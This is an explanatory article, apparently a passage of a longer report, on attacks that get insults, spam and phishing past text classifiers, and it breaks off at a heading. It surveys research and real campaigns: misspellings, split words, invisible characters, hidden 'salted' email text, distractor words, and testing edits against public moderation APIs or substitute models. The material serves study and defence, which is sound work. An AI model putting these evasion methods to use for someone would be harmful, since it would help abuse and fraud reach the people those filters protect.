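# Rule-based attacks on text classifiers and how they compare with search and gradient attacks

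## What does it mean to attack a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and forums and social networks use them to find insults, hate speech and scams in posts. An attack on a text classifier is a deliberate change to a text that makes the classifier put it in the wrong category, usually so that a forbidden message gets past a filter. Such attacks predate today's neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that two research groups showed in 2004 how altered messages defeat the simple linear classifiers in spam filters.

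Attackers can put very different amounts of effort into changing a text. A rule-based attack applies fixed, simple edits, such as inserting a space in the middle of a word, and needs no language model, thesaurus or knowledge of the classifier's internals. A search-based attack submits many versions of a text to the classifier to find which words to change and how. A gradient-based attack uses the classifier's internal derivatives to choose its edits. All three happen after training, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself.

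Researchers disagree about whether elaborate or simple attacks teach defenders more about real danger. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argue that real attackers get by with simple tricks that research has neglected. NIST, however, warns that defences tested only against weak attacks have a history of falling to stronger ones.

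### From a message to a verdict

Suppose a forum runs a toxicity classifier on every message before it appears, and one member writes about another, "That idiot should stop posting." The message and its scores are invented, but the steps are those of a typical modern system.

A tokenizer first cuts the message into tokens, the units that the model works with. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* explains that most current models use subword tokenization, which keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces, so "annoyingly" may become "annoying" and "ly". An algorithm chooses the pieces, typically by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The forum message contains only common words, so its five words and full stop plausibly become six tokens.

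The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers and combines these lists, layer by layer, into a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means a stronger prediction that the message is toxic. Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold. If the forum message scores 0.94 and the forum's threshold is 0.5, the verdict is "reject".

The people who run the platform choose the threshold as a matter of policy. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a free service for developers that returns a score and a true-or-false flag for each category of harm. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. Mozilla.ai's *openai moderation guardrail* wraps that service and adds its own threshold, 0.5 by default, which a developer can lower to block borderline text that OpenAI's flag lets through. A plug-in for the forum software Discourse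 works the same way with scores from Perspective, a toxicity service from Google's Jigsaw unit. (Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day.) Two forums can therefore use the same model and reach opposite verdicts on one message. For example, an edit that lowers the insult's score to 0.41 gets it past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.3.

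Tokens matter to an attacker because a small change in spelling can greatly change how a word is split into tokens. People can easily read "doctro" as "doctor". In the tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual language model, "doctor" is a single token, but *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects a model's behaviour, shows that the misspelling splits into "doc" and "tro", neither of which means a physician. The study found that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be less robust to such noise than those that use smaller pieces. "Idoit" may split in the same way, and the model then has to infer from the fragments what it would have got directly from the familiar token.

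Some evidence suggests that tokenization causes much of the problem. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared BERT, a widely used text model, with a similar model that processes text as an image and so has no tokens for a typo to disrupt. The image-based model was harder to train and less accurate on clean English, but it lost substantially less accuracy as typing errors accumulated. These errors were noise, whereas an adversary would put each typo where it does the most harm, so the comparison is better evidence of why typos reduce accuracy than of how much an attack could reduce it.

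### The formal definition

An adversarial sample is a text altered on purpose so that a classifier labels it wrongly. (Many papers say "adversarial example" for the same thing.) Chen and colleagues put the definition in symbols. Let x be the original text, y its correct label, and f(x) the label to which the victim classifier, the one under attack, gives the highest probability. Let δ stand for the attacker's edits and x* for the altered text. Then x* is an adversarial sample if

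f(x) = y and f(x*) ≠ y, where x* = x + δ.

The plus sign is loose notation for "with the edits applied". With two labels, "toxic" and "harmless", the probabilities sum to 1, so picking the more probable label is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. If a forum uses a different threshold, f has to include it.

In the forum example, x is "That idiot should stop posting." and y is "toxic". The classifier labels x correctly, with a score of 0.94. If x* is "That idoit should stop posting." and scores 0.41, the classifier labels x* incorrectly, and both conditions hold.

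The first condition rules out cases where the classifier missed the original insult, since those are ordinary errors and there is nothing to attack. The second condition assumes that y is still the correct label after the edit. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), makes this explicit by giving the original and the altered text the same true label. If the attacker changes the message to "That person should stop posting.", the classifier may well pass it, but it is arguably right to do so because the insult has gone. The altered text has validity if it still carries the message the attacker wanted to send, and people have to judge whether it does.

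The definition is also broader than the forum's problem because it covers wrong labels in either direction, so an edit that gets an innocent message blocked would count too. Roth and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which need a particular one. The two are the same for a classifier with two labels, but they differ when a filter sorts messages into "toxic", "spam" and "harmless", since someone who wants to post an insult gains nothing if the filter labels it spam.

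### Edits to characters, words and sentences

A character-level edit swaps, deletes, inserts or substitutes characters inside a word, as in "That idoit should stop posting." It breaks up tokens and relies on readers to recognize the intended word, which they do easily.

A word-level edit replaces a whole word with another of similar meaning, such as "idiot" with "fool" in "That idiot should stop posting." The spelling is still correct and the tokens are ordinary, so the attack depends on the classifier responding less strongly to "fool" than to "idiot". The attacker needs a source of substitutes, such as a thesaurus or a language model, and a substitute that fits one sense of a word may read strangely where the word has another sense.

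A sentence-level edit can rewrite the whole sentence, for example as "The forum would be cleverer without that person's posts," which keeps the insult but contains no insulting word. Automating this takes a program that can paraphrase. A much simpler sentence-level edit leaves the insult unchanged and appends something friendly, such as "Have a nice day." These added words are called distractor words, and they are meant to make the classifier more likely to choose the harmless label. ROCKET, the rule-based attack from Chen and colleagues, combines distractor words with character-level edits.

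### What the attacker can observe

An attacker still has to find out which edit works, and how hard that is depends on access to the victim classifier.

An attacker with full access has the model, including its architecture and parameters. NIST uses the common term "white-box" for this case and assumes the attacker also knows the training data. The attacker can calculate how a small change in the numbers representing each token would affect the score, and use the result to choose the edit. NIST concedes that this assumption is very strong but defends it as a test against the worst possible adversary. In intermediate cases, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, for example.

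An attacker with access only to scores cannot inspect the model but can submit texts and see the score for each. Suppose misspelling "should" in the forum message lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.93, while misspelling "idiot" lowers it to 0.55. Neither edit gets the message through at a threshold of 0.5, but the attacker now knows to work on "idiot".

With decision-only access (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label"), the attacker sees only the verdict, pass or reject. The classifier would reject both misspellings in the last example, so the attacker could not tell the nearly successful edit from the useless one.

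An ordinary user of a platform has decision-only access, and often less. Chen and colleagues assume that the user sees a clear pass or reject. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe spam defences at Facebook that reveal less than this. A post must pass four layers of checks, which look in turn for automated behaviour, illegitimate account access, abnormal patterns of activity and, finally, forbidden content. A blocked user typically cannot tell which layer was responsible. The response may be a ban, a removed post, a puzzle to prove that the user is human, or nothing for the time being, and the same post can draw different responses on different occasions. An edit can therefore meet the formal definition of a successful attack on the content classifier, and the post can still fail to appear.

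According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its database of moderation decisions, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that removes or restricts a user's content to give that user a statement of reasons. The contents the Commission lists include the type of restriction, the grounds, and the facts and circumstances of the decision, but not a score.

The boundaries between these levels of access are not strict, though. Discourse's plug-in can ask people whether they are sure about a message they are still composing if its score is above the forum's chosen threshold, so an attacker can learn the verdict before posting. OpenAI's moderation service gives developers the scores themselves. If an attacker knew that a platform relied on a public service like this, nothing obvious would stop them from signing up as a developer and testing edits there, although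 they still wouldn't know the platform's threshold. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it with full access, and hope that the results carry over. NIST reports that researchers demonstrated this by evading Proofpoint's commercial email filter. So even when a platform reveals only its decisions, a determined attacker may be able to learn more.

### Counting cost and success

A query is one submission of a text to the victim classifier. Suppose the forum rejects the member's original message, rejects "That idiot shuold stop posting." and then accepts "That idoit should stop posting." The attack has used three queries, counting the original message.

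Researchers measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it uses. On a live platform, more queries also raise the risk of detection, because a long run of rejected insults is suspicious. The first of Facebook's four layers exists partly to stop automated scripts that query the system repeatedly in a short time. The query count can mislead as a measure of total effort, however. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a contest in which teams altered ten phishing web pages to evade seven detectors. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed entrant used 608, so the winners look almost twice as efficient by query count. But the winners were two people who made their last submission on day 42, while the third-placed entrant was one person who had finished by day 12. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see how their rivals did, so the difference in work is smaller than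 the difference in days, but they still did more work than the third-placed entrant.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack changes the classifier's verdict. Suppose a classifier is given ten insults, including the forum message, and misses two of them before any changes. Those two don't count, because by definition an attack starts with a text the classifier gets right. If the attack gets six of the remaining eight past the classifier, including "That idoit should stop posting.", its success rate is 6/8, or 75%.

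The choice of denominator affects the reported results. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to TextAttack, a software library for such experiments, describes an attack that uses misspellings against a classifier of film reviews. The classifier labelled 157 of 200 reviews correctly. The attack succeeded on 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%, at an average of 32.7 queries. The classifier still labelled the other 29 correctly, so its accuracy under attack, which is measured over all 200 reviews, was 14.5%. Accuracy under attack reflects both the classifier's ordinary mistakes and those the attack caused, so it can be low for a poor classifier even when the attack adds few mistakes.

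Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The distance from "idiot" to "idoit" is 2, because swapping neighbouring letters counts as two substitutions. The distance from "idiot" to "id iot" is only 1, for the inserted space, and from "idiot" to "fool" it is 4. Appending "Have a nice day." gives a distance of 17, counting the space before it, but leaves the insult intact. Replacing "idiot" with "saint" gives a distance of 3, less than for "fool", but turns the insult into something close to a compliment.

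## How do people evade text filters in practice?

Nearly all the text filter evasions that researchers and security companies have documented use simple edits: misspelling a word, splitting it, or adding harmless text. Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell email filters. They can examine millions of real messages, but they know much more about the messages they caught than about those they missed, and they have an incentive to promote their products.

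### Hidden text in email

Many emails, like web pages, consist of source code that the recipient's email program turns into what appears on the screen. The code can include text that the recipient never sees, for example because its colour matches the background. A filter that works from the source code still processes this text, so the sender can add words that affect the filter's score without the recipient noticing. Security companies call this practice "text salting".

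Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, monitored the use of hidden text in malicious emails from March 2024 to July 2025. Its analysts inspected the emails' source code to see where senders had put the text, what it consisted of and how they had concealed it. The text was most often in the message body, but some senders put it in attachments or in the preview line that an inbox shows beside the subject. One phishing email posing as a message from the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield had a hidden preview line offering four soup recipes.

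The hidden text had several purposes. Some senders put random or invisible characters inside brand names and other telling words, so that a filter searching for "Norton LifeLock" would not find it. Others added harmless sentences. For example, one scam that impersonated PayPal included good news about an order. One English phishing email contained hidden French words, which confused the language detector in Microsoft's filtering service. In attachments, irrelevant comments in the code made automatic analysis harder. The first two tricks are the character-level edits and distractor words of the forum example, but here the recipient can't see them, so they don't spoil the message.

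To estimate how common concealment is, Talos searched emails for a handful of styling instructions that can hide content. Customers of its filter had reclassified these emails between July 30 and September 1, 2025, presumably because the filter had got them wrong. Talos charts the results without giving percentages in the text, and describes concealment as much more frequent in spam and other malicious mail than in legitimate mail. That is plausible, but the sample can't support an exact ratio for email as a whole, because reclassified mail is not typical. The count also includes innocent uses of the same instructions, such as hiding tracking images or storing alternative layouts for phones.

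Talos shows that senders use hidden text, but not how often it gets a message delivered. It claims that putting random characters between keywords significantly increases a campaign's success, but gives no measurement, and it calls the effect on filters "underexplored". Talos also gave the source code of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small language model, which labelled the email "Request Action". After Talos added hidden text, the model labelled it "Schedule Meeting". So hidden text can work on a model that receives the raw source code, though Talos showed this in its own experiment, not in an attack it had caught.

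Reports from 2026 suggest that attackers are now also trying to evade AI-based filters. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) counts more than a million emails since April in a campaign that promised gift cards and expiring reward points. The emails hid stories, small talk and project notes, which added words like "puppy" and "rhythm" to dilute words like "rewards". Barracuda detected these emails, so the million is a count of attempts. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, presents them all as evasions, but Barracuda does not say how many reached an inbox.

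Other observers are more cautious. The email security company Sublime Security put such attacks at less than 1% of the traffic it saw, according to Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*. Wescott, a researcher, told the technology news site IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct cases in the week of the interview alone, but added, "We did not see it work".

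### A campaign of split words

Microsoft (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of a simple edit in use. Starting on February 9, 2026, the senders of a phishing campaign that offered business loans put an invisible character inside words such as "funding". Recipients saw the ordinary word, but a filter that looked for exact words would find only "fun" and "ding", and a tokenizer could split the word into unfamiliar pieces, as with "doctro".

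Microsoft had a search rule for messages containing such characters. Matches rose from about 21,000 on February 8 to more than 1.3 million the next day. Volume peaked at 2.37 million on February 26, fell roughly 80% by late March, and dropped sharply again after May 15. The campaign almost stopped at weekends, which is typical of scheduled bulk sending. The senders used hundreds of disposable domains with names built from a small set of financial words. They sent the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, which made it look more like ordinary advertising.

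The invisible characters seem to have achieved little against Microsoft's defences. Over 99% of the messages triggered checks that did not depend on detecting the characters, such as those on links and the sender's reputation. If that rate held on the busiest day, fewer than 24,000 messages got past those checks that day. ActiveCampaign said that its moderation system gave the same results with and without the characters. Both companies have an interest in reporting success, and neither result shows how well the trick worked against simpler filters elsewhere. A sender who pays almost nothing per message may be content with a success rate far below 1%.

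The senders probably got the idea of using this character from AI research. Security researchers had made the little-used set of invisible characters it belongs to well known by using it to hide instructions that a language model would process but a person would not see. Microsoft found the loan campaign while hunting for such instructions. The senders used a single invisible character as a separator and hid no instructions.

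### Respelled words in online comments

People who post on a forum or social network usually can't hide text from other readers, so their edits must be visible. Chen and colleagues reproduce five examples from Chinese social media. In three, the writers replaced, deleted or inserted characters. For instance, an invitation to chat and an insult to a novelist contain characters that sound or look like the intended ones, which Chinese readers can easily decode. The other two include irrelevant text, such as remarks about swollen gums at the end of an advertisement for illicit pictures.

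Chen and colleagues say that such posts easily fool detection systems, but they do not report how they chose the five, how many others they looked at, or whether any particular filter let the five through. The posts illustrate the tactics that ROCKET imitates well, but they do not show how common or successful those tactics are.

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected altered spellings in English on a much larger scale, from more than 18 million texts in nine datasets, including tweets, Reddit posts, Wikipedia comments, search queries and news site comments. They chose datasets with offensive content because these were likely to contain many altered spellings.

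A program then grouped the words by sound. It builds on Soundex, an old method for matching surnames, which keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, using the same digit for consonants that sound alike. "Smith" and "Smyth" therefore get the same code. Le and colleagues' version also treats look-alike symbols as letters, so a zero counts as an "o", and it can keep the first two letters instead of one, which prevents many false matches. To find variants of a word, the program takes all words with the same code and discards those beyond a chosen edit distance. For example, a search for "idiot" could return "idi0t", which is one edit away. The method produced over 600,000 spellings that people had typed.

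Not all 600,000 are evasions. Some are surely accidental typos, and people also respell words for emphasis ("diiirty") or to make a political point ("democRATs"). The collection does not record what the writer intended or whether the platform had a filter.

A study by Le and colleagues suggests that some artificial attacks are poor imitations of what people write. They took more than 3,000 offensive words, generated every variant that each of several attacks could produce, and searched for the variants in 34 million news comments. Only about 7% of the variants from TextBugger, an earlier attack that imitates typing errors, appeared in the comments. For two attacks that use accents or look-alike characters, the figure was below 1%. It was 56% for the study's own collection of spellings taken from human-written texts, but many of those texts were also news comments, which makes the result less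 impressive.

Le and colleagues also turned the collection into an attack. The program first estimates how much each word affects the classifier's output. Starting with the most influential word, it tries the human spellings of that word, keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and moves on to the next word until the predicted label changes. Le and colleagues tested the attack on BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, which they had trained to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. They drew three random samples of 200 texts from each of the three datasets.

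The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three datasets. For the last two columns, a cleaning step first removed accents, replaced look-alike characters and tried to correct misspellings.

| Spellings available to the attack | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT, cleaned text | RoBERTa, cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger's | 83% | 79% | 69% | 64% |
| Human | 75% | 85% | 63% | 84% |
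| Both | 89% | 92% | 83% | 91% |

The success rates in Le and colleagues' summary, about 83% on BERT and 91% on RoBERTa, are for the combined attack on cleaned text. Human spellings alone did worse than TextBugger's on BERT and better on RoBERTa. One reason is that the RoBERTa version tested is case-sensitive, so a change like "democRATs" affects it, while the BERT version ignores case.

Raters preferred the human spellings to TextBugger's. For each pair of altered texts, one from each attack, they chose which better preserved the original meaning and which a person was more likely to have written. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the human spellings scored 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for naturalness among crowd workers, and 0.75 and 0.70 among professional annotators. Raters found "stuupid" more natural than "sutpid", for example, and TextBugger had turned "dumb" into "dub", which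 loses the insult. The ratings only compare the two attacks, so they don't show how often either one preserved the meaning.

People invented the spellings, but this attack chooses among them with a search that needs the classifier's scores, which is not how an ordinary user would choose. A test on Perspective, the toxicity service, gives some idea of how much the search contributes. On 200 toxic comments, what Le and colleagues report as Perspective's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.82 when they replaced half of each text with human spellings at random, and to 0.12 when the combined attack chose the edits. The combined attack could also use TextBugger's spellings, so the search may not explain the whole difference. Someone who respells words by guesswork is closer to the random test, where Perspective still performed fairly well.

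### Web pages that confused a phishing detector

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched for real cases of gradient-based attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They found no evidence of a real incident that involved gradients.

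They then turned to a security company whose commercial phishing detector uses several image classifiers to examine how web pages look, including their logos and login forms. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that looked like possible adversarial samples. The others were unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

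The attackers behind the 100 pages used simple visual tricks, sometimes several on one page. They altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably did not use gradient computations to make these edits.

The detector classifies images of web pages, so this finding applies to text filters only by analogy. The closest parallel is a group of six pages that obscured the wording around the login form with misspellings such as "Passwrd".

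The way the researchers selected pages also limits what they could find, because they left out pages that the detector was confident were harmless. They would therefore have missed any attack that continued until the detector reached that confidence. An attack that stops as soon as the verdict changes could still appear in the sample, since it would tend to leave the page near the borderline, where the detector is uncertain.

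Apruzzese and colleagues write that the only way to be completely sure how someone made a page would be to ask the attacker. In slides for a February 2023 talk, they repeat the question "Do real attackers compute gradients?" and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)," which is a much weaker claim than the title of their paper.

### Does "none observed" mean "none happening"?

The lack of known gradient-based evasions is some evidence that they are rare. This evidence is stronger if people would be likely to notice such an evasion.

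A successful evasion triggers no alert, so it may be discovered only if a recipient complains or an analyst happens to look. It enters an incident database only if someone then describes it publicly. Discovery can depend on luck, as it did with the loan campaign. Its senders were splitting words in over a million messages a day, and Microsoft found this out through a search rule it had written for a different attack.

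Even an analyst who has the altered text often can't tell how the attacker produced it. A person guessing, a program trying random edits and a program following gradients could all produce "idoit". *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) discusses a gradient-based attack on malware detection and notes that a real attacker might instead try random changes and keep the best one. Because attackers can search systematically without gradients, evidence that they don't use gradients doesn't show that they are all guessing. A search also may not leave a trail of queries, since an attacker can run it on a substitute model, as researchers did to evade Proofpoint's email filter.

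The absence of reports is stronger evidence about bulk campaigns, because they give defenders large samples to study. A strange pattern of word substitutions would probably attract attention eventually, as the invisible characters did. Bulk senders also have less need for elaborate methods. For the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft counted about 10.7 million attempts at business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or business partner, and attributed most of the activity to generic messages that took little effort. The absence of reports is much weaker evidence about people who send a few carefully tested messages to chosen targets, because there is so little for defenders to find.

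Chen and colleagues considered elaborate attacks unrealistic partly because they require knowledge of language processing that most attackers don't have. An attacker can now ask a cheap AI tool to write or adapt the code for a published attack, so lack of expertise is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022.

Security companies' reports from 2026, however, mostly describe attackers using AI to do familiar things more cheaply. According to Barracuda, attackers can generate endless harmless stories for hidden text at no cost, so that every email in a campaign is different and harder to track. This is still a rule-based attack in design, but it removes the repetition that would help a filter recognize the campaign. Emily Jia of the security company ReliaQuest, who draws on incident investigations and dark-web forums, finds that attackers mostly fit AI into their existing methods to save time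 and effort.

None of these reports describes a confirmed gradient-based evasion of a text filter. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds no evidence from after 2022.

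## What does a realistic attacker want, and must the changes be hard to notice?

A person who posts an insult on a forum wants its target to understand it, and may not care whether the spelling looks odd. Yet many researchers who design attacks on text classifiers try to make the changes hard to notice. Chen and colleagues think this demand has little to do with real attackers. They think researchers use adversarial samples for several purposes and have failed to separate the requirements of each.

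### Four roles for adversarial samples

Chen and colleagues list four roles for adversarial samples: security, evaluation, explanation and data augmentation. In security research, a sample shows that somebody could get a harmful message past a working filter. Evaluators use samples to test how a model handles text unlike its training data, including the varied ways people write. Samples can also help explain a model's decisions. If changing only "idiot" reverses the classification of "That idiot should stop posting.", the classifier probably relied on that word. Augmentation means adding adversarial samples to the training data to make the model more accurate or harder to fool.

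A good sample for one role can be a poor one for another. Developers who want training data need fluent sentences close to the originals, since a model may learn little from garbled text. Someone attacking a live filter can use a garbled sentence if the insult still comes across. The roles also differ in access. People who evaluate, explain or improve a model usually have the model itself, so Chen and colleagues would let them use its gradients. They argue that an outside attacker sees only the model's final labels. They conclude that attacks designed for access to scores alone may have limited value, because these assume more access than an outsider has and less than a developer has. That conclusion goes too far for services such as OpenAI's, which give outsiders scores.

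### Four complaints about earlier attacks

Chen and colleagues make four complaints about earlier security research on these attacks. Most attacks rely on the classifier's scores or gradients, which ordinary users of a platform don't see. Many are limited to changes that are supposed to be unnoticeable, although an attacker only needs to get past the filter and convey the message. The attacks often need hundreds of queries per text. Many also use thesauri or language models, although not every attacker is an expert in language processing.

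Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a crude sentence about a toaster. PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, changed "place" to "topographic" and "toaster" to "wassailer", an old word for a drinker of toasts. What they call the real-world attack splits the swear word with a space and adds "peace" three times at the end. This version is uglier but much easier to understand. The example is hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often synonym attacks go this wrong.

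*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) supports the complaint about queries. It introduced TextFooler, a widely used synonym attack that needs the classifier's scores. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 166 queries per film review of about 20 words and 4,403 per news article of about 885 words.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They concluded that researchers often assume an impractical number of queries, but that every type of attack they considered was relevant to some systems in use. Respondents generally reported either that people could query a model and see its outputs or that people had no access. The survey is less useful for judging whether attackers can see scores, because it counted both scores and bare verdicts as outputs.

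### Ranking the attacker's goals

Chen and colleagues give first priority to fooling the classifier, preserving the harmful message, and keeping queries and computation low. They measure these by attack success rate, validity and the number of queries. They give second priority to small changes, measured by edit distance, and to good writing, measured by the number of grammar errors and by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability.

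Suppose one attacker changes the forum message to "That id iot should stop posting. peace peace peace" and another changes it to "That saint should stop posting." Both versions pass the filter after the same number of queries. The first has an edit distance of 19 and reads badly, while the second has an edit distance of 3 and reads well. Chen and colleagues' ranking still places the first higher, because the second no longer insults anyone.

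The secondary goals still matter when they don't interfere with the first three. If two versions meet those three equally well, an attacker should prefer the more fluent one. Chen and colleagues also concede that spam and fake news get more of the response the attacker wants when they look natural, but they defend the ranking as a rule for cases where the goals conflict.

### What has to survive the edit

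Whether an altered text is valid depends on what the attacker wants to convey, which varies by task. In toxicity detection, the text must still be abusive. "That idiot shuold stpo potsing." is valid despite three misspellings because the insult is intact. Replacing "idiot" with "eccentric" changes only one word but removes most of the abuse.

For spam, Chen and colleagues define the harmful content as an illegal or time-wasting message. A spammer who advertises loans can rewrite every sentence as long as the email keeps the offer and a working link or telephone number. If an edit breaks the link, the email arguably still meets this definition because it wastes the recipient's time, but the spammer gains nothing from it.

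Fake reviews are harder to fit into the definition. Chen and colleagues say that an attack must preserve the inauthentic or untrue comment. But a review is often fake because of who wrote it and why, and rewording it can't make it genuine. Taken literally, the definition would accept changing "This cream cleared my skin" to "This cream emptied my hide". Chen and colleagues' human raters evidently applied a stricter standard, since they gave some attacks on fake reviews low validity scores. A seller who pays for reviews also has a stricter standard, because the praise has to survive and shoppers have to believe it.

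An attack can therefore have a high success rate even if many of the altered texts are useless to an attacker. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares the usual success rate with one that counts only texts whose meaning human annotators consider unchanged. If an attack changes the verdict on eight of ten texts but preserves the meaning of only four of those eight, the two rates are 80% and 40%.

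### How the requirement moved from images to text

The demand for unnoticeable changes comes from research on image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with tiny changes that made a network mislabel them. To find such an image, they looked for the smallest change r that solves this problem:

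minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here x is the original image as a list of m pixel values, l is the chosen wrong label, and ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The last condition keeps every pixel within the permitted range. In one set of examples, a network labelled all the altered images "ostrich", though they looked unchanged to a person.

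Szegedy and colleagues were studying how neural networks generalize, not what an attacker would need. A network that recognizes new images well should give two nearly identical images the same label, so its failure is surprising only when the changes are tiny.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a simpler limit, ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. In their best-known demonstration, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. They also cut a network's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on such images. The limit is useful for this kind of training because researchers can assume that the original labels are still correct without asking anyone to check them.

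Text has no equivalent of a tiny change to a pixel. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), Zhang, Sheng and colleagues point out that readers easily see a changed character or word, and that deleting a single negation can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore needed a substitute for the pixel limit, and many chose a minimum similarity between the original and the altered text. Jin and colleagues require

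F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε,

where F is the victim classifier, X is the original text and X_adv the altered one. To calculate the similarity, a separate model called a sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers. If the two lists are p and q, their cosine similarity is

cos(p, q) = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σ pᵢ² · √Σ qᵢ²).

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. TextFooler also compares individual words this way and keeps only substitutes that score above 0.7.

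A high score does not guarantee that people will see the same meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of reviews, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, below the 4 that means "agree". In one review, a film's "romantic ride" became a "sappy motorbike".

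Morris and colleagues then used human judgements to set stricter thresholds, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. These changes cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT on short film reviews from 86.6% to 10.6%. The word threshold made the most difference. Removing it raised the success rate to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. Much of the original attack's success therefore depended on word substitutions that a stricter check would reject.

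The encoder can be wrong as well. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020), Morris changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the similarity score was still 0.93. An attack that relied on this score could count the victim classifier's new answer as a mistake even though the meaning had changed.

Chen and colleagues present similarity thresholds as a way to make changes imperceptible, and call them unnecessary. This is only partly fair, because researchers also use the thresholds to preserve meaning, which Chen and colleagues rank among the most important goals. Without some check on meaning, replacing "idiot" with "saint" would count as a successful attack. A better objection is that sentence-level thresholds are a poor check on validity. Adding a long string of friendly words would probably lower the similarity score even if the insult stayed intact.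 The change from sitting men to standing women, however, would pass a threshold of 0.9.

### When does it help to go unnoticed?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already made a broader version of the argument, mostly about images, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They sorted attacks by what the attacker is free to do. The strictest rule allows only changes that nobody could detect. Under looser rules, the attacker must preserve the content of a given input, produce an input that doesn't arouse suspicion, or include a certain kind of content. Some attackers face none of these restrictions. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to follow the strictest rule, and found no compelling example.

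In one of their cases, a person illegally streams a boxing match. The stream has to evade a copyright detector, but viewers want to see the fight and will put up with obvious cropping. Spammers have even more freedom, because they can write a new advertisement from scratch. The formal definition of an adversarial sample assumes an original text, but a spammer may have none to preserve.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtle changes can help. The attacker may find it easier to deny having done anything, or may get to use the same method for longer before anyone detects it. How much this matters depends on who sees the text and what the attacker wants from them.

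Phishing and fake news work only if readers believe them. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) describes a fake news story that was altered to get past a detector and ended up referring to a "Donald Hobo", which would make most readers doubt the story. Email senders can avoid this problem by hiding any text they add, but fake reviewers usually can't.

Human moderators are a further obstacle, particularly if readers report a post. An abuser may not mind if a moderator deletes an insult after its target has read it, but a fake review has to stay up long enough to influence sales, so its author has more reason to avoid attention.

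A spelling checker may also find or correct an edit before the text reaches the classifier, as Zhang and colleagues note. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if an attacker repeatedly uses a method that doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples of its output and train a new model on them. Rules such as "split a word and add 'peace'" are easy to counter this way, and Microsoft's search rule for invisible characters worked on a similar principle. But innocent people make typing errors too, so a filter that treated every misspelling as suspicious would block a lot of ordinary posts.

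### Do people notice word-level attacks?

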